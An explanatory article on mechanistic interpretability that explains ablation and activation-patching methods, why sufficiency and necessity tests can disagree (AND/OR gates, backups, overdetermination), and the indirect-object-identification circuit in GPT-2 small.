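# When Sufficiency and Necessity Ablations Disagree in Mechanistic Interpretability

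## Removing, keeping and restoring parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal computation. Much of the work is localisation, in which a researcher picks one behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. Researchers usually check a candidate part by interfering with the network. The part is necessary if disabling it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with everything else disabled. The two checks often identify different parts.

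Most networks that researchers study this way are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Knowing how transformers work makes the checks easier to follow.

### The running sum inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards but that researchers in this field still often study, has twelve. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position separately.

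None of these components overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum after layer ℓ as

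h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k(h_{k−1}) + MLP_k(h′_k)), with k running from 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 is the embedding, Attn_k is the combined output of the attention heads in layer k, and MLP_k is the output of that layer's MLP. The heads receive h_{k−1}, the sum at the start of the layer, and the MLP receives h′_k, the sum after the heads have added their output. The formula leaves out a rescaling step that the survey treats as a minor correction. Because the result is a sum, we can ask how much any one term contributed. But each term also depends on the sum so far, so changing an early component changes the input to all the later ones.

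A "component" here is anything the researcher can change separately from the rest of the network. It can be an attention head, a single neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input).

After the last layer, the network converts the final sum into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the logit. To measure a behaviour, researchers most often take the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one, such as "Rome" minus "Paris" for the Colosseum prompt. A logit difference of 3 means the model gives "Rome" about twenty times the probability of "Paris", since e³ is roughly 20.

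In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other measures. A component that adds a vector to the residual stream changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, whatever the other components have done. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Taking the difference also cancels the effects of components that raise the logits of all city names equally, which have nothing to do with identifying where the Colosseum is. Accuracy misses any component whose contribution is too small to change the top answer.

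### What to put in a component's place

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that lacks its usual information, then running the rest of the network. Several replacement values are possible, and they differ in what they preserve of the original output.

Zero ablation is the obvious way to remove a component, because replacing its output with zero deletes it from the sum. Its weakness is that it also removes any constant part of the output, which later components may depend on. A head may add much the same vector on every input, with small variations that carry the information. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a name, points out that zero is an arbitrary value and reports that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

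Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If a head outputs a name, for example, its mean still indicates that the output is a name, but not which one. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. In the sentences they studied, one of two names always occurs twice, and the model uses the repetition to find its answer. Averaging over those same sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

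A mean can also be a value that the network never produces. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of a component whose outputs all lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, where no real output lies. If replacing an output with such a mean makes the network perform badly, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the missing information.

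Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the component's output with its output on another input, drawn at random. The network really does produce this value, and resampling keeps the natural variation. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, which sets out a method for testing explanations of a network, gives these reasons for preferring resampling to zero or the mean. But the new value carries information about the wrong input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, the loss of what the component contributed about this input, and "spoofing", the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another, or give later components contradictory information of a kind that never came up in training. Only deletion measures the component's importance. To isolate it as far as possible, Li and Janson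 propose a fourth replacement, the constant that harms performance least, which they find by numerical search.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reported that the replacement value can change a result. It does not always do so, since the effects of zero and mean ablation were closely correlated in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

### The Colosseum and the Louvre

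The activations on "The Colosseum is in" carry many facts, including that the text is English, that it states the location of something, and that this thing is the Colosseum. Ablating a component with any of these replacements removes its share of all those facts. Activation patching makes a narrower change by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another, where the two inputs differ in only one respect.

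Heimersheim and Nanda pair the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in" with the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the other while overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones. The later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream. The researcher then reads the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", and repeats this for the next component.

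Copying can go in either direction:

- **Noising** puts corrupted activations into the clean run. The model reads about the Colosseum, but one component's output comes from the Louvre run. If the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" collapses, that component's normal output was necessary to maintain the behaviour.
- **Denoising** puts clean activations into the corrupted run. The model reads about the Louvre, and one component's output comes from the Colosseum run. If "Rome" takes the lead, that output was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

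Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and denoising an MLP raises the corrupted figure to +1.5. The patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points between the two runs, or 75 per cent. However, the model strongly favours "Paris" on the Louvre prompt, so a patch that merely scrambles the computation will lower the logit for "Paris" and improve the difference without making "Rome" any more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

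Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a location, so components that process the language or the request for a location give nearly the same output in both runs, and swapping their activations has little effect. To find the components that register the language, the researcher would take the source activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro". To find those that select which fact to recall, the researcher would use two prompts that name the Colosseum, one asking for its city and the other for its country. In Li and Janson's terms, a matched prompt gives only a partial ablation because the replacement activations still carry whatever the two prompts have in common, so any claim that a component is necessary is relative to the contrast tested.

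### Three experiments on a set of components

A single component rarely accounts for a behaviour, so researchers propose circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that researchers think produces a given behaviour. Some studies ablate whole components. Others ablate connections, or edges, by changing what one component passes to another while every other recipient still gets the original. Either way, researchers can run three separate experiments.

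| Test | Input | What the researcher changes | The set passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove test | Clean | Ablates the set, leaves the rest intact | The behaviour breaks |
| Keep test | Clean | Ablates everything outside the set | The behaviour survives |
| Restore test | Corrupted | Copies in the set's activations from the clean run | The behaviour comes back |

When the replacement values come from the corrupted prompt, the remove test is noising applied to the set, and the keep test is noising applied to everything else. The restore test is denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising are not mirror images of each other, and that a component's being necessary to maintain a behaviour does not imply that it is sufficient to restore it, or the reverse. (The simplest demonstration uses two components feeding a logic gate.)

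Researchers describe success in either the keep test or the restore test as sufficiency, so the two are easy to confuse. In a keep test, the components in the set compute their outputs during the run, from a stream to which all the other components contribute only replacement values. In a restore test, the set's outputs are recorded from a clean run in which every earlier component worked normally, and components outside the set can respond to those outputs in the patched run. A late component can therefore pass a restore test because of what earlier components, which the researcher never patched, computed in the clean run. In the extreme case, copying the entire final state of the residual stream from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run would produce exactly the logits of the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher would learn nothing about where the model looked up the city. Heimersheim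 and Nanda therefore interpret successful denoising as showing that the patched components form a cross-section of the circuit, which can be much less than the whole circuit.

### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues introduced a notation that makes the keep and remove tests easy to compare. F is the logit difference averaged over a set of prompts. F(M) is its value for the full model M, F(C) is its value when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and F(M without C) is its value when only the circuit is ablated.

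Faithfulness is how close the circuit's score, F(C), is to the full model's score, F(M). Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where 0 is perfect. Many later papers use the ratio F(C)/F(M), where 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues call that ratio the sufficiency score and pair it with a necessity score, 1 − F(M without C)/F(M), which is the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is removed.

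Suppose that F(M) is 4, F(C) is 3.6 and F(M without C) is 3. The circuit alone reproduces 90 per cent of the behaviour, but removing it reduces the behaviour by only 25 per cent. These results are consistent, because F(C) and F(M without C) are measured on two different altered networks and need not add up to F(M).

A network with every component ablated may still score above zero, and that part of the score should not count towards a circuit's faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore subtracts the fully ablated score from both the top and the bottom of the faithfulness ratio. If that score were 1 in the example above, faithfulness would fall from 0.9 to 2.6/3, or about 0.87. The ratio can also exceed 1 when components outside the circuit make the right answer less likely and the keep test ablates them. A circuit that outscores the full model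 does not explain it better, so it helps to look at the gap as well as the ratio. The gap is an average, so it can be zero even when the circuit scores too high on some prompts and too low on others. Ablating enough of any network will break it, so a fair test also needs a comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

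That paper and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* both use "completeness" for the effect of ablating the circuit itself. Wang and colleagues use the word in a stricter sense, which requires the circuit and the model to still agree after the same parts are removed from both.

Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. In two recent studies, the scores disagree in opposite directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of neurons for sixteen prompts in the style of children's stories and scored them by the probability of the expected word. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95 per cent of the full model's probability. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases, and for some prompts much of it remained. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026)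 studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things. Ablating just 20 highly ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, although the circuits that sufficed for the behaviour were often large and spread out.

A researcher who ran only the keep test would have reported a small circuit for some of those story prompts, and one who ran only the remove test would have reported a compact core for animacy. Either might well have called the result *the* mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to that step, because a patching result shows that changing a set of components is enough to change the output, while calling the set "the mechanism" means claiming that it is necessary and that there is no other. Running both tests is the obvious remedy, but it raises the harder question of what a researcher has learned about where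 the behaviour is when a set of components passes one test and fails the other.

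## Two components feeding one gate

When a set of components passes one test and fails the other, a researcher has learned as much about the rest of the network as about the set. The smallest network where this can happen has two components, A and B, that both feed a third. A and B can each be intact or ablated, which gives four cases.

### One experiment with two names

Take any set of components S and call everything else in the network R. A remove test on S and a keep test on R both mean ablating S and leaving R intact. With the same replacement values they are the same experiment, so the scores are equal. In the notation of Wang and colleagues,

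F(M without S) = F(R).

So S is necessary exactly when R is not sufficient. A researcher who runs both tests on S has really run two keep tests, one on each half of the network, and they can come out in four ways:

| S alone | R alone | Verdict on S | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives | Sufficient, not necessary | S and R can each produce the behaviour |
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour breaks | Sufficient and necessary | Only S can produce it alone |
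| Behaviour breaks | Behaviour survives | Neither | Only R can produce it alone |
| Behaviour breaks | Behaviour breaks | Necessary, not sufficient | The behaviour needs parts of both |

If S is sufficient but not necessary, R can also produce the behaviour on its own. If S is necessary but not sufficient, neither S nor R can produce it alone. In both cases R gets the same verdict as S, so the tests give no reason to place the behaviour in one rather than the other, whereas the two middle rows each favour one side.

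*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out that a circuit complete in Wang and colleagues' strict sense must be both sufficient and necessary, because it contains every part that affects the behaviour. If R contains a backup route for the behaviour, S is not complete, however well it performs alone.

The equation holds only if both tests use the same ablation method, such as mean or resampling ablation, and ablate the same kind of unit, such as whole components or edges. It does not cover the restore test.

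### Ten points from two inputs

Suppose a behaviour scores 10 points when A and B are both intact and zero when both are ablated. The third component could combine A and B in several ways. An OR gate gives the full score if either input is present, an AND gate requires both, and an additive gate gives 5 points for each input present. The last row of the table shows a lossy backup, where B adds nothing while A is intact but recovers 7 of the 10 points when A is ablated.

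| Gate | A alone | B alone | Both | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B | Loss from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Additive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Lossy backup | 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 | +7 |

The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses. If L is the loss from a removal,

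interaction = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B).

When it is positive, A and B can compensate for each other, so removing them one at a time understates what they do. When it is negative, single removals count the same points twice, so the two losses under AND add up to 20 for a behaviour that scores only 10. Someone who removed only one component at a time would conclude that neither input to the OR gate matters, and that A in the last row contributes only 3 points, although A alone can produce all 10.

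In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of ablating a set of components is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more. Ablating components one at a time measures none of these interactions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and even more triples.

Gates like these can be built from ordinary model components. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built toy versions from two attention heads and a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In their AND and OR gates, each head outputs 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, and the next unit receives the sum, x. If that unit computes ReLU(x − 1), it outputs 1 only when both heads are intact, which is AND. If it computes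 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it outputs 1 when at least one is intact, which is OR. For the additive gate, they raised one head's output to 1.5 and used ReLU(x), which gives 2.5 with both heads and 1 or 1.5 with one.

The heads are identical in the AND and OR versions. Whether head A is necessary depends entirely on what a later unit does with the sum, so a researcher can't determine it by inspecting A alone.

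### Which gates each direction of patching reveals

If neither A nor B reads the other's output, patching produces the same four cases with "corrupted" in place of "ablated". Noising A starts with both inputs clean and corrupts A. Denoising A starts with both corrupted and restores A to its clean value. Under OR, noising A changes nothing and denoising it restores all 10 points. Under AND, noising A removes all 10 points and denoising it changes nothing. If the inputs are additive, noising A removes 5 points and denoising it restores 5.

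Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising suits AND gates and denoising suits OR gates. Suppose components A and B feed a gate C, and we patch one component at a time. If C is an AND gate, noising finds all three components, but denoising finds only C because restoring A alone leaves B corrupted. If C is an OR gate, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C.

The gap between the two directions is itself informative. For side-by-side components, the denoising effect minus the noising effect equals the interaction, and it is the same whether the researcher patches A or B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for one component and all the routes that bypass it. (They subtract in the opposite order, so redundancy has a negative sign in their single-component results.)

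Most components in a transformer act in sequence, and denoising can overstate the importance of a late one. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words.

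Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the neuron still lacks a clean "Peace". But denoising the neuron alone restores the behaviour completely, because its output from the clean run already includes the effects of the head and the embeddings. A keep test on the same neuron would fail, because with the head ablated, the neuron would receive "Peace" without "Nobel".

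If the researcher patches connections in the same circuit instead of whole components, restoring the behavior takes fewer connections than preserving it. Restoring two is enough, the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then passes on the right information by itself. If the researcher instead corrupts every connection outside the circuit, three have to stay clean: those two and the one from the head to the neuron.

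### Gates in GPT-2 small

Researchers rarely know in advance which gates a network contains, and they usually use an algorithm to search for a circuit. Chen and colleagues worked out what three common algorithms would find at each gate. ACDC removes edges one at a time and leaves out those whose removal makes little difference. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each edge with all the others intact. EdgePruning learns a mask over all the edges at once, balancing accuracy against the number of edges it keeps. All three normally use noising.

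Their first corollary is that noising and denoising both recover complete additive gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. At an OR gate, if ACDC removes A first, the behaviour doesn't change, so it leaves A out. Removing B then breaks the behaviour, so ACDC keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. EAP finds neither, because it scores each input while the other is still working. EdgePruning keeps one of the two, depending on the mask's starting values.

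Their second corollary concerns the smallest circuit that does best on each test:

- For the best faithfulness, it needs every edge of the AND and additive gates and any one edge of each OR gate.
- For the greatest damage on removal, it needs every edge of the OR and additive gates and any one edge of each AND gate.

The smallest circuit that works alone and the smallest whose removal breaks the behaviour can differ even in a network we fully understand. In a toy network from the same paper, A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates, each worth 5 points. Keeping only A1, A2 and A3 preserves all 10 points, but removing them leaves A4, which still produces 5. Removing A1, A3 and A4 reduces the output to 0, but keeping only those three gives 5. Each test also has a second, equally good answer with three inputs, and only the full set of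 four passes both tests.

Chen and colleagues propose running the search in both directions and comparing the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. The two searches have to return about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, for instance, it will include additive edges that the denoising search was too strict to pick up, and these will be mislabeled as AND.

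Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with Wang and colleagues' name-completion task, then removed one or both edges into the same receiving component. In the conference version of the paper, they report how strongly the receiver still affected the output, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. The last column shows the result of applying the interaction formula to their figures.

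| Label | Both edges | Only one edge | Only the other | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.26 |
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 | +0.03 |

These are close to the idealised gates, though part of the pattern follows from the labelling, since an edge is labelled OR because removing it alone does little and restoring it alone does a lot. More independent evidence comes from the jobs that Wang and colleagues had already assigned to the heads. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same job, as we would expect of spares, whereas AND gates usually joined heads with different jobs.

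The proportions of the three gates depended heavily on the algorithm. In circuits of 1,000 edges for the name task, ACDC found between 259 and 429 edges of each type. EdgePruning found 605 additive edges, with only 395 left for AND and OR together. EAP also found relatively few OR edges. EdgePruning scores edges individually, which understates the effect of an edge that acts on a gate jointly with another edge. Since the network and the task were the same each time, these figures are a poor guide to how common redundancy is in GPT-2 small. However, additive gates contributed the most to the output on all three tasks the researchers tested.

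Searching in both directions improved results on the remove test without hurting those on the keep test. With 1,000 edges, removing the ACDC circuit cut the model's accuracy on the name task to 40 per cent when the search used noising alone and to 33 per cent when it used both directions. For EAP the figures were 39 and 26 per cent. Chen and colleagues also extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. Circuits found by noising alone differed more for every algorithm, task and size they tried. Their explanation predicts this if an algorithm that uses noising alone has to pick one input of each OR gate arbitrarily.

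Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, studied how circuits shift when developers train a model further, and needed to know when two tasks compete for the same components. They argue that looking only at which components the two circuits share would be misleading, because a shared component may be one of the inputs to an OR gate, in which case the task can do without it.

### Overdetermination and preemption

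Philosophers of causation encountered the problem of OR gates long before anyone ablated a neural network. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis set out in 1973. On Lewis's definition, an event E depends on C if E would occur if C did, and would not occur if C did not. Ablating a single component tests the second condition.

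Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and the bottle shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by the single-removal test neither throw caused it to break. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each would have been enough.

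If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it had she missed. This is preemption, in which one cause is active and also stops another from taking effect. Mueller counts the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small as preemption, and writes that single ablations will find the active component, but that a researcher must ablate it first to find the backup.

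That depends on the backup being imperfect. If Billy never misses, the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw, and an ablation that measures only the output will detect neither thrower. Backups in networks do seem to be imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the original component looks weak but is still detectable.

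The final score cannot distinguish a lossy backup that activates when A is removed from a gate that passes on the larger of two inputs worth 10 and 7, because both give the scores 10, 7 and 10. A restore test, which copies B's clean activation into the corrupted run, can tell them apart. It restores 7 points if B is always active, but nothing if B activates only in response to the loss of A, because B was idle in the clean run. Denoising therefore finds redundant components that work in parallel and can miss a backup that sits downstream of the component it replaces.

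According to Mueller, two neurons can overdetermine a later one, even in a network that adds up numbers, because the later neuron saturates. If either neuron alone pushes it close to its ceiling, the other adds almost nothing, and removing just one has little effect. The overlap may exist only on narrow data. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both feeding a neuron that predicts the names of countries. The two would look interchangeable on questions that mention both subjects, but more varied questions would show the difference. Mueller therefore recommends using varied data and testing in both directions, by ablating a component when it is active and activating it when it is not.

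When Mueller wrote, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so ablating one component is enough to detect its effect. A year later, Chen and colleagues measured OR edges that come close to a real case, although these are single connections in a small model.

Legal theorists use a more forgiving definition of a cause, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, illustrates it with Jane and Julie, who both poison Bob. The test rightly counts both women as causes whether each gives a lethal dose, so that neither dose is necessary, or each gives half of one, so that neither is sufficient. But if Jane gives half a dose and Julie a whole one, Jane does not count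 as a cause, because any sufficient set that includes her half also includes Julie's whole dose, which is sufficient without it. Dyrkolbotn thinks Jane still contributed, and proposes to treat causes as contributions. The lossy backup raises the same difficulty. If a set must earn 9 points to count as sufficient, B is not a necessary element of any sufficient set, even though it supplies 7 points when A is removed.

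### Pass marks and components that pull the other way

Real scores are graded, so the experimenter has to choose how high the score must be for the behaviour to count as surviving. The same network can look like an AND gate or an OR gate depending on that threshold. In the additive pair, each input adds 5 points to the score. With a threshold of 6, neither input is sufficient and both are necessary, as in an AND gate. Lowering the threshold to 4 makes each input sufficient and neither necessary, as in an OR gate.

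The lossy backup is just as sensitive to the pass mark. With a pass mark of 9, A is both sufficient and necessary. With a pass mark of 6, A is no longer necessary, because B now passes alone. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for small sufficient sets in networks modelled on maps of real nervous systems, found the same dependence. Its alternative circuits of 148 and 149 neurons passed only with a looser tolerance, and it concluded that researchers should always report the tolerance with a claim of sufficiency.

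Graded measures can register the small effect of a weak cause, but Mueller argues that the problem remains because researchers generally then set a threshold to decide which components belong in the circuit. Redundant components are the most likely to fall below it.

The interaction also depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that its size is at most the product of how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves everything that bypasses it, and how sharply the later computation curves between the two. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of the attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name task, with a corrupted prompt containing three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Two components could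 therefore look additive in one study and redundant in another because the second used prompts that differed more.

The four gates also share the assumption that keeping more components never lowers the score. If that holds, adding components to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Every sufficient set must then share at least one component with every set whose removal breaks the behaviour, because otherwise the removal would leave the sufficient set intact and the behaviour would continue. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a duality of this kind and use it to search for small circuits.

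The assumption fails in practice because some components work against the behaviour. If the helpful components add 20 points in total and the harmful ones subtract 10, the whole model scores 10. A circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones also scores 10, so it looks perfectly faithful, and adding the missing components one by one would make it look worse. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposal is to score circuits by KL divergence, which penalises departures from the model's output in either direction, but this also picks up differences unrelated to the behaviour.

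Hadad and colleagues give a stranger example, in which three components feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component carries the right answer. The other two carry identical copies of an irrelevant signal, which cancel each other. Removing one copy breaks the circuit because nothing cancels the other, but removing both doesn't change the output, so each copy is necessary under the remove test even though the pair is not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing noising with denoising cannot identify gates of this kind.

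Ablation effects can also change sign in a real network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads for the name task and ablated the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52, the same sign as for an AND gate. In an AND gate, however, removing the second input has no effect once the first is gone. Here, with the circuit ablated, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so ablating every head lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone.

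## Completing a sentence with a name in GPT-2 small

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, used in several earlier examples, is one of the most closely studied circuits in a language model. It contains a redundancy that surprised the researchers who found it. The model works almost as well without the three heads that write the answer.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. The sentences came from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and either name could come first. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3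 per cent of the sentences.

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### From the repeated name to the answer

An attention head takes a weighted mix of information from the positions up to its own, and it "attends" to the positions with the largest weights. The weights depend on a query, which the head computes at its own position, and on a key at each position it can attend to. In the example sentence, the circuit works in three steps:

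1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads get the same information less directly. Two previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend to that copy.
2. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up what the earlier heads recorded there. Their output changes the queries of the heads in the next step, which then attend less to "John".
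3. Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary".

These steps use 16 heads. Of the other ten, two push against the right name and eight are backups.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching, which changes what one head sends directly to a chosen recipient and freezes all the other heads at their original outputs. They took the replacement values from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names. When the recipient was the logits, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, caused the largest drops. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.) They then searched for the heads that most affected the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the search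 back to the start of the circuit.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences where one or both signals were wrong. The results fitted a simple formula, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T.

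P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is the other name. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model predicted "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John".

If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model chose the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent.

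### Sufficient sets of 26 heads and of three

For the keep test, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone achieved 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

They left the MLPs intact throughout, so the 26 heads are sufficient only when the MLPs are intact. Here too, removing components one at a time understated their combined effect. Ablating any single MLP other than the first made little difference, but ablating all of them except the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

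Another kind of sufficiency test gives a much smaller set. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looked for the fewest heads whose outputs at the last word, copied from a run on one prompt into a run on another, would reach a pass mark of 0.9. Three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, so the three together did far more than the sum of their separate effects, as the inputs to an AND gate do under denoising. A pass mark of 0.95 required four heads. In five other models of the same design, which Stanford researchers had trained from different random seeds, two or three heads were enough to reach 0.95.

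The two answers are compatible because copying outputs between runs works like a restore test, which finds only a cross-section of the circuit. The earlier heads have already detected the repeated name in the source run, and the name movers can still respond in the new run.

### Ablating the name movers

Each type of head in the circuit has several copies, so Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers they had found, all at once, to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. The heads that write the answer in the intact model are therefore not necessary to produce it.

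With the name movers still ablated, they repeated the path-patching search and found other heads writing the answer directly. They picked the eight that did not belong to another group and had an effect above 2 per cent, and called them backup name movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, so the group's name is somewhat misleading. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second.

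Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but the model in the next section was trained without dropout and also compensates for damage. The two heads that push against the right name also changed after the ablation. This change matters for a rival explanation, covered in a later section, that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tested on these same heads.

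### Completeness and minimality

Anyone relying on the keep test alone would have had no reason to include the backups. Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups and no heads that push against the answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's score.

To explain the problem, they imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that feed an OR gate. C₁ passes the keep test perfectly, but an explanation that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of what the model uses. They therefore introduced completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit C, the incompleteness score

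|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the imaginary model, let the proposed circuit be C₁ and remove all of it from both sides. Nothing is left of the circuit, so it fails, while the model still succeeds by using C₂. If the behaviour is worth 10 points, the incompleteness score is 10.

Completeness includes both of the simpler tests. When K is empty, the formula gives the faithfulness gap from the keep test. When K is the whole circuit, it compares the model after a remove test with a network with every head ablated. Every other K contains some but not all of the circuit's heads, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

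Wang and colleagues could only sample the circuit's subsets, which they did in three ways. Ten random subsets all gave small incompleteness scores, as did removing one whole class of heads at a time. The third method was a greedy search. At each step, it drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and removed the one that most changed the circuit's score. They ran this search ten times and kept the sets with the highest incompleteness, which reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference.

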